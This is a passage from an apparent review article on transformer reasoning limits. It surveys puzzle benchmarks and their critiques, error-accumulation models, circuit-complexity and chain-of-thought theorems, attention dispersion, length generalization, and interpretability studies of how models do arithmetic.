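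Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves, which is far harder to find than a valid one, although the checking program accepted any valid sequence. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum". Yet in the two-disk example, Claude's output still mentions an instruction to find the minimum sequence, so the models may have worked on a harder problem than the one they were graded on.

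Other critics blamed chance, arguing that a model that picks thousands of tokens at random will eventually pick a bad one. To test this, the Apple team ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. R1 did slightly worse, solving no puzzles with eight disks, where it had solved 18% with sampling, and none with four blocks in Blocks World, where it had solved 44%. Random picks are therefore not the main cause. Errors can still accumulate, though, because models also make mistakes at temperature zero, as the copying tests showed.

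### The same puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the experiments on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten runs per size. To rule out output length as a cause, they asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the last one had reached. Gemini still failed consistently with eight or more disks.

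This is strong evidence against output length as the cause of the failures, but short replies do not remove the other difficulties. The whole solution still needed 255 correct moves, and Gemini had to work out at each stage how far through the plan it was. GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model, rarely made a wrong move in the million-move run, but its prompt gave a rule for the next move. The Gemini prompts were lightly edited versions of Apple's. Working out the current place in the plan may be harder than making the next move.

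Two copies of Gemini that took turns did worse than one working alone. They struggled with four or more disks and often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

The results for River Crossing were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only puzzles that have a solution, and found that Gemini could reliably take 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. It did worst with four or five pairs and three seats. The four-seat puzzle is easier because one pair can ferry the others over, one pair at a time, with every actor always beside the right agent. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 trips but no planning. This method doesn't work with three seats, so the solver has to search. Gemini also had little trouble with two-seat boats, although most of Apple's models had failed with three pairs and two seats.

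The Tower of Hanoi collapse at around eight disks and the fall in reasoning length therefore hold up against the objections, at least for early 2025 models working without tools. The objections do invalidate the River Crossing results for six or more pairs, and the Tower of Hanoi results above 12 disks are not evidence about reasoning. The River Crossing failure at three pairs seems to be a weakness of particular models. A curve of accuracy against puzzle size is not enough to support Shojaee and colleagues' broader suggestion that reasoning models face a fundamental barrier, because it does not show why accuracy falls.

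### Newer models and other puzzles

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (April 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, using a program to check every answer. Each puzzle had five or six levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of all tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Average accuracy fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4, but the point of decline varied widely from puzzle to puzzle.

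| Puzzle | Levels that all six models passed | Best results beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 1–2 | Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 4 |
| Water Jug (measuring an exact amount with two jugs) | 1–3 | Gemini 3 Pro passed level 4; none passed level 5 |
| Satisfiability (true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions) | 1–2 | GPT-5 Pro passed every level up to 6 |
| Rubik's Cube | 1–3 | DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 6 |
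| Sudoku | None | GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 passed level 1 |

GPT-5 Pro, the best model overall, failed the Tower of Hanoi at a level that DeepSeek V3.2 passed. The levels are a matter of judgment, so level 4 of one puzzle may not be as hard as level 4 of another. The program that checks Checker Jumping is also flawed because it accepts a jump over a checker of either color, so some of the passes on that puzzle may have broken the rules.

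The Sudoku result also looks suspicious. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved all five normal puzzles and four of five hard ones in Solo, a type of Sudoku. Utsho and colleagues required the finished grid as a single string of 81 characters, so one misplaced digit would make the answer wrong. The format may account for some of the failures, but the grids may also have differed in difficulty.

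*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) tests models of late 2026 on a version of twenty questions in which the players must single out one abstract from a set. Larger sets take more rounds. The questioner cannot detect a wrong answer, so a single wrong answer loses the game. With 16 abstracts, five leading models from the GPT, Gemini, Grok, Kimi and GLM families gave no wrong answers in 40 games, while Claude Opus 5 gave a wrong answer in five of its eight games. Its ability to tell abstracts apart did not decline as the sets grew, and nearly all its losses came from wrong answers. Eight games is a small sample, but a strong recent model can evidently fail on a small puzzle for reasons that have little to do with size.

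### A steady error rate can look like a collapse

Accuracy can decline abruptly even when a model follows the right algorithm, because a small, constant error rate per step is enough to cause this if the number of steps grows quickly. Utsho and colleagues instead expected a gradual decline if models carry out algorithms and an abrupt one if they match patterns. Under the $p^n$ model, a solver that gets 99.5% of Tower of Hanoi moves right would score as follows.

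| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. The solver is as accurate on each move with ten disks as with five, but its scores appear to collapse. Utsho and colleagues give this formula themselves. They define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls most steeply, but every falling curve has such a point.

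An early first mistake is also consistent with accumulated error. At an error rate of 1% per move, the first mistake comes around move 100 on average if the solution is long enough, and that is about where Apple's models went wrong with ten disks. But a constant rate doesn't explain why, in Apple's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve. The larger puzzle seems to have been harder from the start.

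Programming tasks test the formula more directly. In *Playing Psychic*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) built larger tasks by feeding one program's output into the next, and tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both from 2025. If errors on each program were independent, accuracy on two programs would be the square of accuracy on one, and accuracy on three would be the cube. The table compares these predictions with R1's scores.

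| Task | One program | Two: score (predicted) | Three: score (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | 94% | 79% (89%) | 79% (83%) |
| Fill in a missing block of code | 69% | 17% (48%) | 16% (34%) |
| Translate from Java to C | 94% | 92% (88%) | 90% (83%) |
| Translate from Java to Fortran | 58% | 53% (34%) | 48% (20%) |

In the first two tasks, almost all of the drop in performance comes with the second program, and adding a third makes almost no difference. If the drop came from accumulated error, each added program would lower performance. The difficulty seems to be combining programs at all, especially when the model must fill in code that depends on distant parts of the text. Translation scores are higher than the formula predicts, perhaps because some programs are easy to translate in any combination. The smaller QwQ-32B did worse, falling from 42% to 28% to 11% on Java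 to Fortran.

Fang and colleagues found that in the failed attempts at filling in code, the models lost track of values passed between functions or repeated the same sentences until they ran out of tokens.

### When the number of possibilities explodes

A second explanation is that the model has to search for a solution, and the number of possible positions grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Checker Jumping with ten checkers of each color has nearly 3.9 million positions. If a model finds solutions by trying alternatives, a slightly larger puzzle can exceed its token budget.

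The puzzles have few possible positions, though, at the sizes where the models Apple tested failed. River Crossing with three pairs has at most 128 arrangements of people and boat, many of them illegal, and Checker Jumping with four of each color has 630. A patient person could work through the first with pencil and paper. Claude misjudged which positions were legal with just two pairs, which suggests a simpler problem than the number of positions. A search fails at any size if the solver rejects legal positions and accepts illegal ones.

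The need to search better explains Gemini's trouble with four or five pairs and three seats. The 100-pair puzzle takes many more trips, but they follow an obvious pattern, while the smaller puzzles have few solutions and many dead ends. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also report that Gemini used the most tokens on these smaller puzzles, which is what we would expect if it were searching.

### Stopping before the work is done

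The fall in reasoning length suggests a third explanation, that models stop too soon on large problems. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw a similar fall in Gemini's tokens per request once the puzzle had eight or more disks, and took it as a sign that the model had implicitly judged the puzzle too hard to solve. The two copies of Gemini that took turns kept using many tokens but still failed.

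GPT-5's results in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* are just as mixed. It tried each level of each puzzle five times, and the table gives the average number of tokens it used per try.

| Puzzle | Normal: solved | Normal: tokens | Hard: solved | Hard: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | 0 of 5 | 17,833 | 0 of 5 | 5,402 |
| Mosaic | 4 of 5 | 21,926 | 0 of 5 | 8,904 |
| Dominosa | 5 of 5 | 39,934 | 0 of 5 | 21,611 |
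| Range | 4 of 5 | 24,657 | 0 of 5 | 24,440 |
| Lightup | 5 of 5 | 16,346 | 0 of 5 | 29,066 |
| Keen | 5 of 5 | 13,840 | 0 of 5 | 40,030 |

On Keen, GPT-5 used nearly three times as many tokens and still solved nothing, so a drop in effort cannot explain its failure there. Mosaic fits the third explanation better. The clearest sign of stopping too soon is on Solo, where GPT-5 failed all five easy puzzles after about 800 tokens each but solved all five normal ones with about 7,250. It may have answered the easy ones without working them through.

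The problem also appears in exam questions. *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, May 2026) rewrites four-option multiple-choice questions without changing the knowledge needed to answer them. The original options become numbered statements, exactly one of which is true, and the new options are claims about those statements. If statement II is the true one, "only II is true", "I or II is true" and "III is false" all hold, and the model must select every correct option.

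On difficult questions, scores fell from 57% in the original form to 32% in the new one for GPT-5.4, from 57% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 60% to 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across all twelve models, accuracy was 31% when one option was right and 12% when two or more were right. In 58% of replies, the model stopped after finding one or two right options, even though it had identified others in its chain of thought.

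Accumulated error is an unlikely cause here. Liu and colleagues count about 16 logical operations in a typical question. To explain GPT-5.4's drop, the model would have to get nearly 4% of them wrong, a high error rate for judgments as simple as whether "III is false" follows from "only II is true". Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to training on questions with a single right answer, which rewards a model for stopping at the first answer it finds. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model differently.

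Thirty graduate-level volunteers scored 84% on the original questions and 79.5% on the new ones. The volunteers all answered the same 30 questions, while an adaptive test picked questions to match each model's ability, so the two groups' percentages are not directly comparable. On the test's ability scale, which accounts for the difference in questions, the volunteers' scores fell by about 0.3 points and the models' by 1.0 to 3.1.

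### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Accumulated errors, a rapidly growing search and early stopping can all produce the same curve of accuracy against puzzle size, and more than one can occur at once. For example, a model that skips its intermediate steps may also make more mistakes per move. Telling these causes apart requires changing one factor at a time.

To test whether accumulated error explains the failures on larger puzzles, researchers can restore the correct position after each mistake and let the model continue. If accumulation is the only cause, accuracy per move will be the same at the start and the end, and the same in a large puzzle as in a small one. Lower accuracy from the first move of the larger puzzle would point to some other cause.

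A test of whether search causes the failures should keep the number of steps fixed and vary the number of dead ends. Satisfiability problems suit this well. When each condition involves three variables, randomly generated problems are hardest at about 4.26 conditions per variable and easier on either side. A model that fails because of search should do worst near that ratio and improve beyond it. If it fails because each extra condition is another chance to make a mistake, its accuracy should keep falling as conditions are added.

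To test the effect of early stopping, researchers should keep the puzzle the same and vary how much the model reasons. They could ask the model to continue whenever it stops short, or set a minimum length for its reasoning, and see whether the first wrong move comes later. They should also count unfinished lists of legal moves separately from lists that contain an illegal move, since asking for the rest of the list can fix only the unfinished ones.

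## Can a transformer carry out an exact algorithm in principle?

Puzzle experiments test particular trained models, so they cannot show whether the same kind of network would do better with different weights. Mathematical proofs can show this because they cover every possible setting of the weights. Most of these proofs concern the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

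A transformer is a stack of layers, often several dozen. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and every layer updates all the lists. Within a layer, each position gathers information from earlier positions through attention. An attention head gives each earlier position *j* a score $s_j$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

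The head then passes on a weighted average of what it found at those positions. Each layer runs many heads side by side.

A transformer layer processes all positions at the same time, which makes transformers fast to train. But the model produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. If every step of a procedure needs the result of the previous step, and each step takes at least one layer, a 60-layer network can carry out at most 60 steps per pass. A longer procedure fits in one pass only if there is a way to do it in fewer sequential steps. This is possible when adding 1,000 numbers, because many of the additions can happen at once.

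### Circuits as a measure of depth

Complexity theory describes such shortcuts with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve at any input length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. These circuits can include threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if at least *k* of its inputs are 1.

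Parity, the problem of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, is in TC0. One level of gates tests whether there is at least one 1, at least two, and so on. A few more levels use the results to compute whether the count is odd. A longer string needs more gates but no more levels.

In the class NC1, gates have at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling that length adds a fixed number of levels. P contains every problem an ordinary program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, such as *n*² or *n*³. TC0 lies inside NC1, which lies inside P. Most theorists believe each class is larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it.

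In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a log-precision transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0. Log precision means that the numbers inside the network have roughly as many digits as it takes to specify a position in the text. The proof uses the fact that attention mostly adds up numbers from many positions, which threshold gates can do at a fixed depth. A circuit of fixed depth can therefore simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers. They speculate that any design as easy to run in parallel will have similar limits.

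Higher precision would not help, since *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the limit to precision far beyond anything practical. Real models use lower precision, 16 or 32 bits per number however long the text is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a stricter limit for this case, showing that a network that rounds after every addition cannot even determine the parity of a long enough string.

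### Shuffling five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row in the order ABCDE, and a list of instructions rearranges them. "Swap the first two" gives BACDE, "move the last cup to the front" then gives EBACD, and repeating the swap gives BEACD. If both swaps come before the move, the result is EABCD. The result depends on the order of the instructions, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough to work out where the cups end up.

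The task is to compose a long list of permutations, or rearrangements, of a few objects. Barrington proved in 1986 that, for five objects, this is as hard as any problem in NC1. Unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it in one pass for lists of every length. For four or fewer objects, there are shortcuts that need only a fixed number of layers.

The limit may apply only to very long lists, though. A network could combine neighboring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 instructions. If each round took three layers, a 60-layer network could do 20 rounds, enough for about a million instructions. The theorem therefore cannot explain why a large model fails on a list of 30. Such a failure suggests that the model did not learn the pairwise method in training.

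The task becomes easy if the model writes down the order of the cups after each instruction. Each new order depends only on the previous order and the current instruction, and *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that one or two layers are enough for such a step. Each written order is fed back in at the bottom layer, so the model can use the network's full depth for every step.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the five-object task. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers, while models that wrote the running result solved the task even with few layers. To check whether the written steps helped only by providing more information during training, the team trained other models to predict the running results without being able to read them back. These models still could not solve the task well.

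*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) similarly reports that small transformers trained on such problems were always right with a chain of thought but fell to chance when the researchers erased it. Open-weight reasoning models also fell back to the baseline without their chains of thought.

### What written steps add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that how much a chain of thought adds to a transformer's expressive power depends on how the chain's length grows with the input.

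| Written steps for an input of *n* tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | Little more; still only problems that need very little memory |
| About *n* | Every task that tracks one of a fixed number of states, including the five cups |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The last result has two parts. First, a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, and the transformer uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote at its current position on the tape. A transformer can therefore solve any problem in P with a chain of thought of polynomial length. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run each pass of the transformer in polynomial time, so a polynomial number of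 passes cannot solve anything outside P.

The proof uses an idealized form of attention and a slight change to the standard design. It also allows very long chains of written steps. An algorithm that takes *n*³ steps would need a billion of them for an input of 1,000 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical.

### Looking up a fact about a fact

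*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studied a shorter task. A prompt lists each person's mother, then each woman's profession, and ends with the question "What is the profession of John's mother?" Answering it requires composing two functions, "mother of" and "profession of".

Their proof treats the parts of the prompt as people who send each other messages. Whoever holds the list of professions does not know who John's mother is, and so has to send enough information to cover every possibility. For *n* women and *n* possible professions, that takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. A single attention layer can carry only $H(d+1)p$ bits from that part of the prompt, where *H* is the number of heads, *d* is how many numbers each head outputs and *p* is the number of bits per number. The layer must therefore sometimes answer incorrectly if

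$$n \log_2 n > H(d+1)p.$$

With 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the right-hand side is 198,144 bits, and the limit applies to lists of about 14,350 women or more. If the list is twice that long, the layer gives the wrong answer at least 18% of the time, averaged over all possible lists and questions.

The theorem is weak support for Peng and colleagues' claim that this limitation is a root cause of hallucination, because the theorem covers only a single layer. A second layer could look up the profession after the first had found the mother. A model can also write the mother's name before looking up her profession. Longer chains of lookups are harder. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to networks with several layers by composing more functions. Peng and colleagues also proved that, when a single layer must apply a function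 repeatedly, each time to the previous result, the number of written steps it needs grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$.

### How long must the reasoning be?

Some problems need a chain of thought that grows with the input, whatever method the model uses. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* for transformers in which each head looks at exactly one position. To compute parity, multiply or find a median, these transformers must write a number of tokens at least proportional to the input length. To decide whether a path connects two points in a network of *E* links and *V* points, they must write at least about *E* log *V* tokens.

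The argument is clearest for parity. If the chain is much shorter than the input, one can fix some input bits so that they draw the attention of every head, and the model's answer no longer depends on the remaining bits. But parity always depends on every bit, so a model with a short chain must sometimes give the wrong answer.

The team also trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and left out some intermediate results. Training succeeded when the chain contained at least every third result, but generally not when it skipped more. Replacing the intermediate results with dots helped much less, even when there were more dots than bits.

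In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) used a different idealization, in which each new token can draw on only a small summary and a few earlier tokens. They proved that the chain of thought must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input for three tasks: deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s (majority), finding two numbers that can be added to a third to give a multiple of a given number, and deciding whether a path connects two nodes in a graph.

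They then tested GPT-5.2 on inputs of up to about 100 items, or 100 points for the path task. With reasoning on, it was almost always right, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to the input size. With reasoning off, its accuracy quickly fell to chance. On the number and path tasks, asking it to write out its reasoning in 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the loss, but 200 words brought nearly perfect scores at the largest size. On the majority task, it often refused to count step by step or jumped to a wrong total, although it could solve the task with internal reasoning on.

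These bounds depend heavily on how the transformer is idealized. Majority is easy for the transformers that Merrill and Sabharwal describe, because a single threshold gate can decide it, but Tomlinson and colleagues prove that it needs a long chain of thought in their model. Their model can solve parity in one pass, while Amiri and colleagues prove that parity needs a long chain of thought in theirs. GPT-5.2's failure on majority without reasoning fits the model of Tomlinson and colleagues better than the looser TC0 limit.

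Some tasks need no more written steps as the input grows. Following *k* pointers through a list takes about *k* steps, even if the list is far longer. A fixed limit on reasoning length is therefore harmless for some tasks, but on the majority and path tasks it must eventually cause failures as the input grows.

### Attention that spreads too thinly

Even a single lookup gets harder in a long text, because softmax gives every position some weight. Let δ be the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores. The top position contributes at most $e^{\delta}$ times as much as any other, so with *n* positions its weight satisfies

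$$\alpha_{\max} \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that δ is bounded in a standard transformer with a finite vocabulary. Every attention weight must therefore shrink toward zero as the text gets longer, an effect called attention dispersion.

The text length at which this matters depends on δ. In Gemma 2B, a small Google model, δ averaged 5.7 across the heads on a file of about 4,000 tokens. If δ stayed the same in a text of 100,000 tokens, an average head could give no position more than 0.3% of its attention. But the largest value was 14.8, which allows a head to stay focused on one position in texts of more than a million tokens.

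The team trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, then tested it on larger sets.

| Items in the set | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 89.7% | 53.8% | 12.4% |
| Accuracy with sharpened attention | 98.6% | 89.9% | 57.7% | 14.0% |

The sharpening in the last row adjusts softmax to how spread out the weights already are, and it helped only a little. A more direct remedy is to multiply the scores by $c \log n$, where *c* is a constant. If the right item's score is higher than the others by *g*, the ratio of its weight to each of theirs grows from $e^g$ to $n^{cg}$. When *cg* is greater than 1, this ratio grows faster than the number of competing items.

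*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies dispersion as the cause of failed lookups in very long collections of documents. It studies this remedy and sparse attention, which first picks a shortlist of documents. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give most positions a weight of exactly zero, so attention can stay focused at any length. Other designs can therefore avoid the dispersion that limits standard softmax, but none of these remedies helps if the head gives the wrong item the highest score.

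### From a possible algorithm to a reliable one

A transformer can represent an algorithm if some setting of its weights carries it out. Training may still fail to find that setting, and a model that has learned to solve short problems may fail on longer ones. Merrill and Sabharwal's results on chains of thought concern only what a transformer can represent.

Some transformers can represent parity without a chain of thought, but training on long strings consistently fails to find a solution. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes that would change the answer, which is high for parity because changing any bit changes the result. Earlier work had shown that a transformer can compute such a function only with weights so finely tuned that a slight change ruins the result, and training rarely finds them. A running parity avoids the problem because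 each step depends on only two bits.

Length generalization means success on inputs longer than those in training. Li and colleagues trained separate models for each length of permutation list, so the models' success shows that training can find a solution, but not that the solution also works on longer lists. According to *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), transformers can extend some simple algorithms to longer inputs, but apparently not most. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) adds that using a bigger model or more examples often makes little difference.

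For tasks that suit the transformer's design, *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that an idealized form of training finds a solution that works on longer inputs once the training examples are long enough. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first estimates of the length required and found that more complex tasks need longer examples. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) finds that the number of examples determines how reliably training identifies the right function, while their length determines how far the model can extend it.

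Longer inputs remain difficult even with a chain of thought, because the model must then write a longer chain than any it saw in training. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings, this idealized training reliably extends to longer chains only when the problem is in TC0. Written steps make a transformer more powerful in principle, but this advantage may be lost on longer inputs.

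The trouble comes from two operations, copying arbitrary text and finding the latest of several values for the same item. For copying, Kraus and colleagues propose signposts, which are unique labels, such as numbers, that mark each item so that the model can find its place. For finding the latest value, they propose a change log that records the old and new values at each change, for example "1 → 0". The model can then work out the current value by counting changes instead of finding the most recent entry. With an unlimited supply of signposts and a suitable log, the theory allows chains that extend to any problem a computer can solve.

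In practice the gains were smaller. The team trained small models on lists of up to 30 items and tested them on lists of up to 60. On parity, an ordinary chain failed on the longer inputs, while a change log worked at up to twice the training length. On the five-object permutations, models using signposts succeeded at up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding a change log helped further. Signposts in the prompt also generally helped three older open models, including Llama 3.3 70B. Numbering the items might also reduce errors when copying repetitive lists.

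Current models still differ widely on this kind of task. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) gave ten models documents describing 1,000 room swaps. Using reasoning alone, three models solved all five documents, while five solved at most one. In theory, one written step per swap is enough, so the failures probably come from training or execution.

### Worst cases, conjectures and code

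Most of these theorems concern the worst case. A proof that no transformer solves a problem at every length shows that each transformer errs on some input, but that input may be rare or too long for any real model to read. The claim that a transformer cannot compose permutations of five objects in a single pass also depends on the unproved conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. Amiri and colleagues' bounds don't depend on such a conjecture, but they assume hard attention. Peng and colleagues' result on a single lookup doesn't either, but it assumes a single layer.

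The theorems also don't cover models that can run code. A transformer that cannot compose 1,000 permutations in one pass can write a short loop that does, and an ordinary computer can run it to track the cups. The transformer still has to write a correct program, but the program need not get longer as the list of permutations grows. Tomlinson and colleagues exclude such tools from their model, and Amiri and colleagues suggest them as a way around the limits.

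## Do models learn general procedures or shortcuts?

A general procedure gives the right answer for every input of its kind, while a shortcut works only on inputs that resemble those already seen. Long multiplication is a general procedure and remembering that 12 × 12 is 144 is a shortcut, but both give the same answer to that question. In theory, a transformer that writes out its steps can carry out any efficient procedure, but a high score doesn't show whether it learned one in training. Researchers can find out more by testing a model on problems unlike those in its training, tracing the computation inside the network, or changing a detail of a problem that a general procedure would ignore.

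### Multiplication as a graph

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching pieces of computations they saw in training. To test this, they drew each problem as a computation graph, in which points are values and arrows lead from each value to the results that depend on it. The graph for 7 × 49, for example, follows the steps of long multiplication. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the 3 is written down and the 6 is carried. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carried 6 gives 34, and putting the 3 after 34 gives 343. The length of the longest chain of arrows is the graph's depth, which is one measure of compositional complexity.

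In 2023, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but it failed on larger ones. Training on the full written working did not change this pattern, nor did a much longer training run that cost $50,000.

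When a model solved a problem correctly, the pieces of the problem's graph had appeared in the training data more often than when it failed. This correlation fits the matching hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because common pieces can also be easy, as in products with many zeros.

On four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the model's correct answers followed written steps that contained at least one error. If the model had been relying on those steps, most of the errors would have led to a wrong answer. Dziri and colleagues suspect that many of the products were already in the pretraining data, without the steps.

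Shortcuts can also explain answers that are partly right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and its first digit depends mostly on their first digits. The models learned both patterns. The middle digits depend on nearly all the digits of both numbers, so no similar shortcut produces them.

These results are now out of date. By 2025, the voting system described earlier could solve five-digit multiplications, and GPT-5 could add very long lists of numbers. Dziri and colleagues suggested that transformers might be inherently unable to do long chains of exact steps, which has not held up, but later experiments on combining facts support their finding that training on problems of one size helps little with larger ones.

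### Inside a sum

Dziri and colleagues could not see the internal activity of the models they tested, so they inferred the models' methods from their answers. Researchers at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, while it answered 36 + 59 without writing any steps. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a recognizable property, such as a number ending in 6. The features formed two parallel paths.

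The model uses two paths to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" together activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate an entry in what amounts to a memorized addition table, which gives "the sum ends in 5". The network then combines the two results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

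Neither path carries a 1, but when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method, in which 6 + 9 makes 15 and the 1 moves to the next column. Claude had learned to explain sums from explanations that people write, separately from learning to do them.

The two paths give an exact answer only if the estimate is close enough. If the network took the number nearest its estimate with the right last digit, an estimate of 89 would give 85, which is off by ten.

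Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a larger assortment of rules in four open models. Their main example is how Llama 3 8B solves 226 − 68. To find which parts of the network matter, they replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. A neuron is a single value that the network computes within a layer. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers.

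Many of these neurons followed recognizable rules. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and others were active when the first number was even or fell within a certain range. Each neuron whose rule fitted 226 − 68 made 158 slightly more probable, and together these neurons made it the model's top choice.

The team matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. When Llama got a problem wrong, it still had suitable rules, but they contributed slightly less than usual to the right answer.

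Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorized answers. But for numbers up to 1,000, a good enough set of heuristics would give the same answers as an algorithm, and the two would differ only on larger numbers. Llama 3 also represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input does not contain the separate digits that the method taught in school works on. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that processes one digit at a time might work differently.

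Both studies examined answers that the network produced in a single pass. A reasoning model can instead write out the columns one by one, so that each step requires adding only two digits and a carry, for which a memorized addition table is enough.

### Answers that look likely

A network that learned by predicting text might be expected to make mistakes that look like probable text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested this on tasks with one right answer, where probability should not matter. (Autoregression is the technical name for predicting each token from the ones before it.)

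One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. When asked to reverse a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not.

GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same difficulty. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is over 100 times as common on the internet as one that shifts each letter by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher, but when the same sentence was encoded with a 12-place shift, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." In another test, it correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius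 to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

A year later, the same team repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model did about as well on the rare tasks as on the common ones. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9%.

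The probability of the answer still made a large difference. On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The difference between common and rare tasks also returned on harder versions of the tasks. For example, o1-preview was more accurate at sorting words that all began with *i* into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Even where accuracy was equal, it sometimes used a much longer chain of thought for the rare task, as with acronyms. Reinforcement learning therefore greatly reduced the bias but did not remove it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a module that runs program code might remove it, since a program shifts letters the same way whatever they spell.

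The same bias affects counting. GPT-4 counted a string of 30 letters correctly, but it also answered 30 when the string had 29. McCoy and colleagues point out that 30 appears much more often in text than 29.

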